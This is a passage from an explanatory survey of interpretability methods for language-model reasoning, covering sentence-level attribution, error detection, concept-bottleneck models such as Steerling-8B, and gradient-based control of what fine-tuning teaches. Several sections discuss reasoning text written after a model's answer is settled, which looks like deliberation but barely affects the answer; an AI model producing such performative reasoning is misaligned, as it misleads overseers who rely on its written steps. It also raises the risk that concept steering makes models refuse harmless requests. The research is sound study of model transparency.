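The measure is least reliable for sentences that the preceding text almost determines. If nearly all 100 replacements repeat the original, fewer than ten may be left for the comparison, which makes the estimate noisy. This happens more often with calculations than with plans.

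The same continuations also show how one sentence affects another. In an incorrect solution to a problem about page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32. The final answer was still wrong, so a sentence can strongly influence later text without improving the result.

### Attention between sentences

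The other two methods in *Thought Anchors* use the model's attention. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they called "receiver heads", concentrated on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended mostly to plans, expressions of doubt and checks, and attended little to calculations.

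Attention doesn't prove influence, so the researchers tested it by switching heads off. With all 1,920 heads working, the model was correct in 64.1% of its attempts at 32 problems. Accuracy fell to 27.7% without the 512 strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% without 512 comparison heads from the same layers. The receiver heads matter more, but the difference became significant only when the researchers removed over a quarter of the model's heads, which badly damaged the model whichever set they chose.

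The final method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predicted probabilities of later tokens change. This isolates the sentence's direct effect, because the rest of the text stays the same. In the binary-digits example, blocking the claim of 20 digits (sentence 12) had its largest effects on sentence 43, which states the conflict with 19, and sentence 66, which explains the mistake.

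Bogdan and colleagues take the agreement among their methods as evidence for all of them. Attention blocking and resampling gave positively correlated scores in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling includes indirect effects and is noisy, but with a correlation this low, the two methods will often identify different sentences as important. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

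### Telling correct steps from incorrect ones

None of these scores indicates whether a step is correct. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect errors from the structure of the model's computation. They trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and built an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step. They reduced each graph to statistics such as the number and strength of active features, the density of connections and the length of the paths from prompt to output. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

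They tested it on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The scores below are the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best of nine baselines | Best graph classifier trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
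| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 57.0 |

The baselines used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. The graph classifier had an advantage over eight of them because it was trained on labelled steps and they were not. The only trained baseline, a simple probe on averaged hidden states, scored between 52.9 and 55.9. It was a weak baseline, since for two of the tasks its best layer was the initial token lookup, before the model had computed anything. A stronger trained probe might narrow the gap.

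Even on arithmetic, the classifier would raise too many false alarms to be usable. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are incorrect, so about 3 in every 100 flagged steps would be real errors. Poor transfer between tasks limits the classifier just as much. On two of the three tasks, a classifier trained elsewhere did worse than a baseline that needed no training, which suggests that it had learned what errors look like in only one kind of problem.

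Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two of the model's mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found 14 and then multiplied it by 7 too early. When the researchers set a very active multiplication feature in the graph to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature made the model treat a leading minus sign correctly. Both cases demonstrate well that a feature in a graph can cause an error, but two chosen examples don't show how often such a repair works.

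The experiment also left out searching and backtracking, the hardest part of long reasoning. The researchers chose a model that does neither, and they discarded every step after the first error because its correctness would be ambiguous. This design can't handle a reasoning model that makes a mistake in one sentence and fixes it ten sentences later.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, keep the whole chain and ask which neurons or features contributed to its outcome. They adapt integrated gradients by borrowing a device from reinforcement learning:

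score of a feature = sum over tokens of (activation − baseline) × average along the path of (gradient of the token's log-probability × advantage)

The advantage estimates how much better the outcome was with that token than expected. A right-or-wrong result has no gradient of its own, but the advantage converts it into a weight for every token that came before it. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity to change a model's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed. Li and colleagues report that strengthening the highest-scoring features can improve reasoning. However, the score adds up contributions from all positions, so it shows which features mattered but not in which sentences.

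### Steps written after the answer is settled

A model may also keep reasoning after its answer has stopped changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

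boundary = the sentence i that maximises (confidence after i − confidence after i − 1)

On one mathematics set, the largest rise for gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so its answers tended to form abruptly. Its boundary came after 43–68% of the tokens, depending on the task, while the gemma model's often came after only 13–23%. Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later abandoned it, which is good evidence that the early text influenced the answer.

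Scalena and colleagues compared the reasoning before and after the boundary by changing random numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% after it. The comparison is a little unfair because the first condition also removed all the text after the boundary, while the second left the text before it intact. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the model evidently still uses that text, even if its answer rarely depends on it.

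Sentences beginning with "Wait" are common after the point of commitment, where they look like deliberation but have little effect. Bogdan and colleagues found that expressions of doubt are among the most important sentences, but they examined only the part of each chain before the answer had settled. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost entirely in responses where their probes show a large shift in the expected answer. The position of a "Wait" sentence relative to the point of commitment is therefore a better guide to its importance than the word itself.

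Forcing an answer has the same weakness here as before, because the boundary it finds marks when the answer became available, which can be long after the step that made it likely. In the binary-digits problem, it would probably place the boundary near the sentence that calculates 19 and miss the earlier decision to convert to decimal.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a different check. The experimenters took a step flagged as coming after the model had committed to an answer, replaced it with text of the same length from another problem, and left the rest of the chain unchanged. Across roughly 1,700 cases, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered it by only 2 points. But on PrOntoQA, a logic test whose steps depend closely on one another, replacing the flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.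 A rule for finding unnecessary steps can therefore fail on a new kind of task.

### When the verdict depends on the intervention

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied two interventions to the same reasoning steps. Their prompts list facts about invented entities, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each entity as it goes. In the text test, they replaced one written entity with another and let the model continue. In the activation test, they left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at that entity with those from a run in which the model wrote the other entity. Both interventions should produce a specific new answer, which is a stricter requirement than the answer changing in any way.

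For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% for replacing hidden states at layer 8 and 11.3% for replacing them at random positions. The text edit and the layer 8 replacement disagreed on about one step in seven, and in most of those cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer. The gap between their success rates was widest on the shortest problems, at 20 percentage points.

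Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its written steps. The two tests could also differ because the activation test understates that reliance. A replacement at layer 8 leaves the original word in the text, and information from it can still reach later tokens through the attention heads of the first eight layers. The researchers note that the model receives different information in the two tests, so neither number is simply the correct one.

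The comparison between models is more reliable. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored lower on both tests, and its score on the activation test dropped from 68% on two-fact problems to 30% on six-fact problems, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are small, and the task was artificial, with a prompt that told them to write every step, so the high scores can't be generalized to free-form reasoning.

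Experimenters must also decide what to do with the text after a changed step. If they corrupt step 3 and leave the rest, step 4 may still contain the original result, which the model can copy. This can make step 3 look unnecessary even when the model needed it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore deletes everything after the corrupted step. This prevents copying but also removes any later step where the model might have caught the error, so a step can look essential even if the model could have recovered from the error in it.

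Some evidence suggests that the choice of intervention matters less than this implies. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* compares four interventions on single steps, including deletion, and finds that a step that causes a large change in later hidden states under one tends to do so under the others. However, two interventions can change those states equally and still differ in whether they change the model's answer.

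A reasoning step that the model uses need not involve a mechanism specific to reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that almost all the features that mattered during written reasoning were also active when the model answered directly. Silencing the features that appeared only in written reasoning had no additional effect. The text could still be useful, since it may let the model apply the same features several times in a row.

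### Units and costs

The methods differ in what they score and in how much computing they need:

| Method | Unit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | Sentence | 100 new continuations for each sentence |
| Receiver heads (Bogdan and colleagues) | Sentence | Very little, as the model computes attention anyway |
| Blocking attention (Bogdan and colleagues) | Pair of sentences, averaged over tokens | About one pass through the model for each blocked sentence |
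| Graph classifier (Zhao and colleagues) | Step | A transcoder for every layer, labelled steps, and one graph for each step |
| Outcome gradients (Li and colleagues) | Neuron or feature, summed over tokens | Gradients at several points along a path, for a small set of problems |
| Forced answers (Scalena and colleagues) | Sentence | Up to one pass for each sentence, plus one |
| Replacing hidden states (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane) | The tokens that state a step's result | A run on a changed prompt and a new continuation for each step |

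Resampling an average chain of 4,208 tokens in *Thought Anchors* takes about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Scalena and colleagues reduce the computation their own method needs by training a probe to recognise the commitment boundary while the model writes. Stopping at that boundary shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, though the probe's reliability varied between models and tasks.

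All five groups in the table studied models that were not designed to be interpretable, so their results don't show whether a concept layer would make long reasoning easier to attribute. Such a layer should make each token's logit easier to divide, and might save researchers from having to train transcoders. But the model would still sample tokens and take them as input, and finding out what one sentence changed would still require rerunning the model without that sentence.

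## Building the explanation into the model: prediction through named concepts

Post-hoc tools search a finished model for parts that explain its output, and the search may have no single right answer. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found different features when trained from different random seeds. The model being explained is also one of many that training could have produced. Two models with nearly identical accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input, with a feature counting for the output in one model and against it in the other. Even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation may therefore describe something that arose by chance in one training run.

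The best argument for designing the explanation in advance is that it lets people compare the explanations of different models. Developers can decide before training which concepts exist, what it means for a word to be absent, and how to calculate a concept's contribution. They can then explain every model they train in the same terms. The explanations may still differ, because two models may rely on the same concept to different degrees.

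The idea is older than language models of this size. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. A year later, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which make a prediction in two steps:

concepts = φ(input)

output = ψ(concepts)

A hypothetical bird classifier might first estimate whether a photograph shows a yellow breast or a curved beak, and then choose the species from those estimates alone. A user who sees that the beak estimate is wrong can correct it and recalculate the answer. If ψ, the function that maps concepts to the answer, is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concepts. But training requires a label for every concept as well as for the species.

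Language is a harder case because no list of concepts covers everything that goes into choosing a word. Knowing that a passage is formal and concerns election law doesn't settle whether the next word is "the" or "a". In 2024, concept bottleneck generative models added a second, unlabeled channel for whatever the named concepts leave out. Aya Ismail and Julius Adebayo, who helped develop them, co-founded Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B on the same plan. Guide Labs announced the model and its public weights in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*), and Madsen and colleagues published the full account in August.

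### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. Whether a model qualifies depends on the kind of attribution and the set of interventions, so it can qualify for attribution to concepts but not for attribution to the prompt.

| Condition | Requirement | What is meant to supply it in Steerling-8B |
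|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The things an attribution names are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept layer |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance | A linear path from concepts to logits |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | Training on masked text |
| Interpretation | Each description is accurate about what its concept encodes | Labelled training data and a loss that uses it |
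| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest | Losses that shrink the unexplained remainder |

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern whether the human description is right and covers enough. None of them requires understanding individual neurons or attention heads, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim such an understanding.

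Dividing an ordinary transformer's logit among its layers already partly meets this standard, although nobody knows what a layer's update means. So the case for Steerling-8B depends mostly on interpretation and coverage, which algebra can't guarantee.

### Atlas: writing the descriptions first

A model can learn named concepts only from text labeled with those concepts. Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a pretraining corpus, so they built one with a three-stage pipeline called Atlas.

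The first stage sampled 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. It cut them into 44 million chunks of whole sentences, each chunk about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its subject, purpose and tone. The tags for a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon included "video-games", "how-to" and "technical". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

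The second stage reduced the tags to concepts. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall in the same group. The pipeline discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, and Mistral wrote a short label and a one-sentence description for each of the others. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts. The final list of 33,732 also includes about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment, all taken from fixed lists.

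In the third stage, a smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. It learned only from positive examples. If a chunk lacks a label, the concept may be absent, or the pipeline may have missed it.

The labels are usable, but they often fit their chunks only loosely. A judge rated how strongly each concept was present in its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Concepts from the second stage averaged 3.50, but those the smaller model assigned to new chunks averaged 2.94. The reported success rates, mostly above 95%, include any score of 2 or more, and a 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. The judge was Mistral, which had also written the tags and named the clusters. People who rated small samples from the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, which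 is somewhat reassuring. A later section covers a small human study that tested whether the labels make sense to people.

The list also reflects the corpus. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the sampled documents contain a lot of it. An auditor can use the list to check whether a model is flattering a user only if the pipeline happened to produce a suitable concept.

### A model that learns from masked text

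Most language models write strictly from left to right. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns by restoring missing words. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with a special mask token, and the model predicts what was there:

loss = average over masked positions of −log P(original token | the masked text)

To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 mask tokens. At each step it fills in the position where it is most confident, until the block is full. Then it starts the next block.

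Attention follows the same division into blocks. Each position can attend to all of its own block and to earlier blocks, but not to later ones, so a finished block never changes and the system can store and reuse its intermediate results. Ordinary masked diffusion models let every position attend to the whole text and must recompute everything at each step. An earlier design, Block Diffusion, used the same attention pattern but had to train on two copies of each text, one masked and one clean. Madsen and colleagues dropped the clean copy, which roughly halves the compute needed for training.

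They give two main reasons for choosing diffusion. First, attribution to the prompt requires a learned way to represent a missing word, which masking provides. Second, a concept usually spans a phrase, and a model that fills in a block can express it over several tokens in whatever order works. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) also added it to left-to-right models in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*.

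A token's logit depends on which other positions in its block the model has already filled. This matters for attribution because the context that produced a word can include words that come after it in the sentence.

### The concept layer

The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the scoring of candidate tokens. At each position it takes the hidden state h and passes it through two small networks. One outputs an activation between 0 and 1 for each known concept, meaning each concept on the Atlas list. The other does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and take whatever meaning training gives them. Every concept also has a learned direction as long as the hidden state. The layer then computes

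known part = sum of (activation × direction) over known concepts

unknown part = sum of (activation × direction) over unknown concepts

remainder = h − known part − unknown part

state used for scoring = known part + unknown part + remainder

During mid-training, a short second phase of training, the developers limited each position to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones, so an attribution includes at most 160 concepts instead of thousands.

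The terms in the last line add up to h, so when the model runs normally, the layer splits the hidden state into parts and then puts the same state back together. Even if both networks produced nonsense, the remainder would make up the difference exactly and the model would write the same text. So the architecture alone doesn't force the model to predict through concepts, although Madsen and colleagues describe it that way. It provides a place for concepts, and training has to make the model use that place.

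The earlier design of Ismail and colleagues had no remainder, so it forced every prediction through the two sets of concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared small models with and without a remainder, and kept the remainder because they judged that the models lost too much capability without it.

To remove a concept, a program has to subtract that concept's term and leave the remainder unchanged. If it recalculated the remainder, the remainder would absorb the missing term and the total would stay the same.

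### What each loss is for

Training minimises four losses together:

total loss = language loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

The λs are weights that the developers choose. The language loss, which keeps the text fluent, is the masked-token loss above, computed from the concept layer's output.

The concept loss ties each known concept to its description. Atlas labels whole chunks, so the loss first combines a concept's activations at the chunk's masked tokens into one probability that the concept appears somewhere in it:

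P(concept in chunk) = 1 − product over masked tokens of (1 − activation at that token)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give the chunk a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78, which the loss compares with the chunk's label. One strongly active token is enough to match a positive label, which suits labels that don't indicate where a concept occurs. But 150 tokens with an activation of 0.01 each also give about 0.78, so the loss doesn't train the model to locate a concept. This is a good reason to report concept attributions for whole chunks, as Madsen and colleagues do by summing each concept's contributions over the chunk's tokens.

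Missing labels cause another difficulty. Ismail and colleagues describe an unlabelled concept as unknown rather than absent, but the published formula treats it as absent, so training penalizes the model for detecting a concept that Atlas failed to label. Detection still works well by the pipeline's own labels. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2%, which means that a text with a given label usually gets a higher activation for that concept than a text without it.

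The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of the hidden state that the known concepts do not. Its target is the hidden state minus the part that the correct known labels would produce, and the loss is the squared distance from that target. If both networks predict perfectly, the remainder is zero. Without this loss, most of the prediction could come from the remainder, and the division would still be exact but would explain little of the prediction.

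The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. If an unknown concept carried the same information as a known concept for legal language, the attribution would divide their shared contribution to a prediction between them and understate both. The loss penalises any covariance between the known and unknown parts across a batch of tokens. It detects only linear overlap, which is enough to separate their average effects on a logit but would miss nonlinear duplication.

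This separation was hard to maintain. The independence loss rose from 1.55 after mid-training to 2.86 after fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that an assistant's replies may involve quite different concepts from the user's messages.

Two other techniques make the model depend on the layer. Early in training, when the model's concept predictions were unreliable, the developers often replaced them with the known correct labels. They reduced this from every step to half the time in pretraining, and to none by the end of mid-training. They also randomly deleted parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the model couldn't rely on it. Both techniques stop the remainder from exactly compensating for the concepts, so training favors putting useful information into the concepts.

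### One token's logit, concept by concept

The scoring step is linear, so the three parts of the state become three parts of the logit:

logit(y) = sum over known concepts of activation × (direction · W(y)) + the same sum over unknown concepts + remainder · W(y)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one known concept adds 2.0 to a token's logit and another subtracts 0.3. The unknown concepts add 0.9 in total and the remainder adds 0.2, so the logit is

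2.0 − 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.8

Removing the first concept gives a score of 0.8. This can be calculated without running the model because, unlike in an attribution graph, no later features with thresholds lie between the concepts and the score.

The probability is another matter, because it depends on the rival tokens' logits as well. Say there is just one rival, with a logit of 1.8. The token's probability is then 73%. If removing the concept leaves the rival at 1.8, the probability falls to 27%. But concepts usually support many tokens at once. If this one had been adding 2.5 to the rival, removing it lowers the rival to −0.7, and the first token's probability rises to 82% even though its own logit has dropped by 2.0. A concept with a large positive contribution may therefore have made the token less likely. To find out why the model preferred one token to another, one has to subtract the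 concept's contribution to the rival:

contribution to the preference = activation × (direction · (W(token) − W(rival)))

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of the logit's total magnitude that comes from concepts:

coverage = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

In the example, the known concepts add up to 1.7, so coverage is 2.6 / 2.8, or 93%. For Steerling-8B, average coverage was 88% after mid-training and 89% after instruction tuning. These figures count unknown concepts as explained, although a person or another model must interpret them after training, as with a sparse autoencoder's features. The 88% is therefore an upper limit on how much of a typical prediction the Atlas concepts account for. In the example, the known concepts supply only 61% of the magnitude.

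The logit formula also covers only the last step. It gives an active concept's exact effect on the logit, but not how the transformer's layers activated that concept. Ismail and colleagues trace further back by applying integrated gradients to the concept's activation, which scores each prompt token for its part in activating the concept. Combining these scores with the logit formula links the prompt to the output through concepts, though the token scores are estimates with the usual weaknesses of gradient methods.

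### What it means for a prompt token to be absent

Removal scores can be distorted when the blank that replaces a word is unfamiliar to the model. This is less of a problem for Steerling-8B, which saw mask tokens throughout training, always in place of words hidden from it. If a mask replaces "Dallas" in the prompt about the state capital, the model should treat the city as unspecified and spread its probability over several capitals. The drop in the logit for "Austin" then reflects what "Dallas" contributed.

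Fine-tuning could easily have undone this, because the instruction-tuning recipe that Steerling-8B otherwise follows, from the diffusion model LLaDA, masks only the assistant's final answer. Madsen and colleagues instead masked tokens throughout the conversation, including the user's messages, so that a prompt with a missing word would still resemble the model's training data.

Madsen and colleagues define prompt attribution as the change in the logit when a mask replaces a token, but the scores they report come from integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. This method is less well supported than masking alone because it also uses points between the mask and the actual word. The model trained on both ends of that path but never on the points in between, although they describe the whole path as familiar to the model. The mask is still a better baseline than a row of zeros. Masking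 a token and measuring the change would fit their validity condition more closely, though it could still miss a fact that the prompt gives twice.

### Training data: retrieval and influence

Steerling-8B uses search to trace its output to training data. While labelling the 11 billion training chunks, the Atlas model also turned each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents its content. To find the sources of an output chunk, the system averages the model's internal representation over the chunk's tokens, and a small network converts the average into a vector of the same format. The system then returns the training chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

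Compression makes the search practical by reducing each stored list from 4,096 bytes to 64, which still leaves an index of about 808 gigabytes. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the original chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression does little damage to the search, but it is not evidence that the chunks returned for newly written text are the sources of that text.

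Influence functions estimate a document's causal effect instead. For an output score f and a document z, the usual formula is

effect of removing z on f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how parameters interact. The method requires so much computation because H has 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers can approximate its inverse, but Madsen and colleagues consider the calculation intractable at their scale and cite evidence that such estimates can be brittle. They therefore use retrieval as a scalable substitute, without claiming that it shows causal influence.

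The two methods can disagree even about whether a training page made an output more or less likely. A page arguing that Houston ought to be the capital of Texas might closely resemble an output about Austin, yet training on it could have made "Austin" less likely. An influence estimate for that page can be negative, while a similarity search would rank it as a close match. The search would also probably miss a document on another subject that might have taught the model a sentence pattern it used in the output.

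Even as a measure of similarity, the search does not meet the standard that Madsen and colleagues set. They argue that retrieval is meaningful when it uses the model's own measure of similarity, which is guaranteed if the same encoder is used for both prediction and search. But the index comes from a separate embedding model, which the translating network learned to imitate, so the results depend partly on the embedding model's measure of similarity.

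Guide Labs' March 2026 post *Alignment Without Retraining* went further than the later paper and described retrieval as finding the documents that shaped an output. Its examples don't support this. It lists pages about Abraham Lincoln beside a sentence identifying Barack Obama as the 44th US president, but the model can hardly have learned about Obama from those pages. It also lists a passage on disproof by counterexample beside the start of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Such results can show what kind of material the corpus contains on a topic, but a developer who wanted to remove a behaviour by deleting documents would need better evidence that those documents had caused it.

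### Steering with concepts

If concepts take part in the computation, changing them should change the text. The simplest edit alters an activation just before scoring, and its effect on the logit is exact. For most steering, however, Madsen and colleagues intervene earlier. They add the concept's direction to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards:

new hidden state = hidden state + γ × (concept direction / its length)

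The strength γ is set separately for each concept so that each concept's largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same. The added direction passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the concept layer, so the effect of this kind of steering can't be predicted exactly from the logit formula.

To suppress a concept, they push in the opposite direction and lower the logits of only the tokens that the concept supports. Subtracting the concept's whole effect would also raise the tokens it opposes. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

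The researchers tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present and on quality. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are high. For comparison, they also put the concept's label and description in the prompt.

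| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Less frequent concepts often failed altogether, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to training, which had never included an added concept direction, and the intervention was not valid by their own definition.

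They therefore added steering to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens of text in which individual tokens carried concept labels. During four short phases, they added a concept's direction at the labelled positions and trained the model to activate that concept and give more probability to words typical of it. In a pair of 10-billion-token runs that isolates the effect, steering practice raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, so the main benefit was more readable steered text.

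Even after the full mid-training, steering scored no better overall than prompting the weaker pretrained model for the concept. This is a modest result for a model built around its concepts. Steering can still be useful where a prompt is unsuitable, such as when a developer wants to suppress a topic regardless of what the user writes.

Guide Labs reported that concept control reduced the rate of harmful responses to prompts about weapons, self-harm and other harmful subjects from 80% to 29%. The company says this was a larger effect than that of fine-tuning a LLaMA-8B model on 10,000 corrective examples. Concept control both suppressed the concepts active in a harmful output and copied the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt.

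The reduction is large, but the comparison involves two different base models, and the post gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts. That rate matters because the copied activations could make the model refuse almost anything. Someone would then still have to decide which prompts should receive them. Copying also requires no understanding of the concepts, since it transfers the whole pattern, including unknown concepts. Suppressing one named concept and measuring the change in harmful answers would better test whether the names help.

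## Using interpretability to steer what a model learns

Steerling-8B's developers chose a list of concepts and trained the model to use them. Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes leaving the architecture unchanged and using interpretability to decide what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire calls this intentional design.

The case for steering what a model learns starts from the fact that one training example teaches many things at once. The essay illustrates this with a model trained on texts with arithmetic worked out in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Developers usually discover such side effects by evaluating the model after training, so they find only the ones they test for. They then adjust the data and train again. Reinforcement learning makes this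 harder because the model writes its own training text, so nobody can read it in advance.

Goodfire proposes measuring what a model is about to learn from each example during training, and letting someone choose what it learns. If a user complained, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", a program could look for features whose labels mention pirates and block changes to them, while allowing changes to arithmetic features. For a large training run, a language model would make these choices using a set of written principles. Goodfire admits that developers could fix the pirate problem in other ways, such as rewriting the solutions in ordinary English, but claims that its approach has the advantage of working on each example separately and needing no new data.

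The essay is right about the problem. In work it cites, Owain Evans and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly. The proposed solution depends on whether the tools correctly show what an example teaches and whether anyone can block part of it, and both are harder to establish.

### Splitting a gradient into features

Goodfire's method for seeing what an example teaches combines the gradient with a sparse autoencoder. At one layer, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at each token. This gradient shows how the loss would change if the hidden state changed slightly in any direction. The autoencoder supplies the directions to check, one for each feature:

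score of a feature = average over tokens of [activation × (feature direction · loss gradient)]

The gradient points towards higher loss, and training moves the other way. A negative score means that more of the feature would lower the loss, so training on this text tends to strengthen features with negative scores and weaken those with positive scores. If a chart plots the scores with their signs reversed, its tallest bars show the features that training strengthens most.

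Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has four tokens and the pirate feature is active on two of them. On the first, its activation is 2 and the inner product is −0.3, so their product is −0.6. On the second, the activation is 1 and the inner product is 0.1, so their product is 0.1. The average over all four tokens is −0.125, so the text strengthens the pirate feature.

In Goodfire's chart for the pirate arithmetic, the text also strengthens features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So". Someone checking the text for unwanted lessons could easily overlook these.

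Because the method weights by activation, a feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, however strongly the gradient points towards it. The method can therefore miss features that training would newly activate. The score also describes a helpful change to the hidden state on this text, whereas training changes parameters, which affect every text. A developer wants to know whether the model will talk like a pirate when someone asks about taxes, and the score doesn't show that. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and thinks intentional design will need much better ways to interpret gradients.

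### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The obvious way to block a lesson is to remove its direction from the gradient. If p is the pirate direction, scaled to length 1, then

edited gradient = gradient − (gradient · p) × p

The edited gradient has no component along p, so it does not train the layers before this point to write more of p into the hidden state.

But the training text is still in pirate speech, and the model can still lower its loss by giving pirate words more probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works backwards from the output, so the layers after the edit still receive their full gradients and can learn to produce pirate speech. Earlier layers can also learn to represent it in a direction other than p. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath says that components supporting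 pirate speech exist all over the model, and that if you delete the direction halfway through the model, training will use a later one.

McGrath's rule is to avoid fighting backpropagation, which means changing the training setup so that the loss no longer rewards the unwanted behavior. His example is inoculation prompting. If the developer adds an instruction to talk like a pirate to the training prompt, the model already predicts pirate words, so training on the text does little to make it talk like a pirate in general. The developer removes the instruction at test time. McGrath admires the method but points out that it applies the same prompt to all the data, including examples unrelated to the problem.

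The essay says that algorithms exist for learning the arithmetic without the pirate speech, and that Goodfire has found ways to modify gradients that, in its experiments, training did not circumvent. It gives no results for the pirate example, so the evidence has to come from the methods it names as inspirations and from a later paper by Goodfire's researchers.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

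Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the hidden state instead of the gradient. While the model trains on the new data, a program removes the unwanted concept from each hidden state before the next layer uses it:

hidden state passed on = hidden state − (hidden state · p) × p

If a two-dimensional hidden state is (3, 2) and the pirate direction is (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 2) for the next layer. After fine-tuning, the developer stops removing the direction and the model runs normally.

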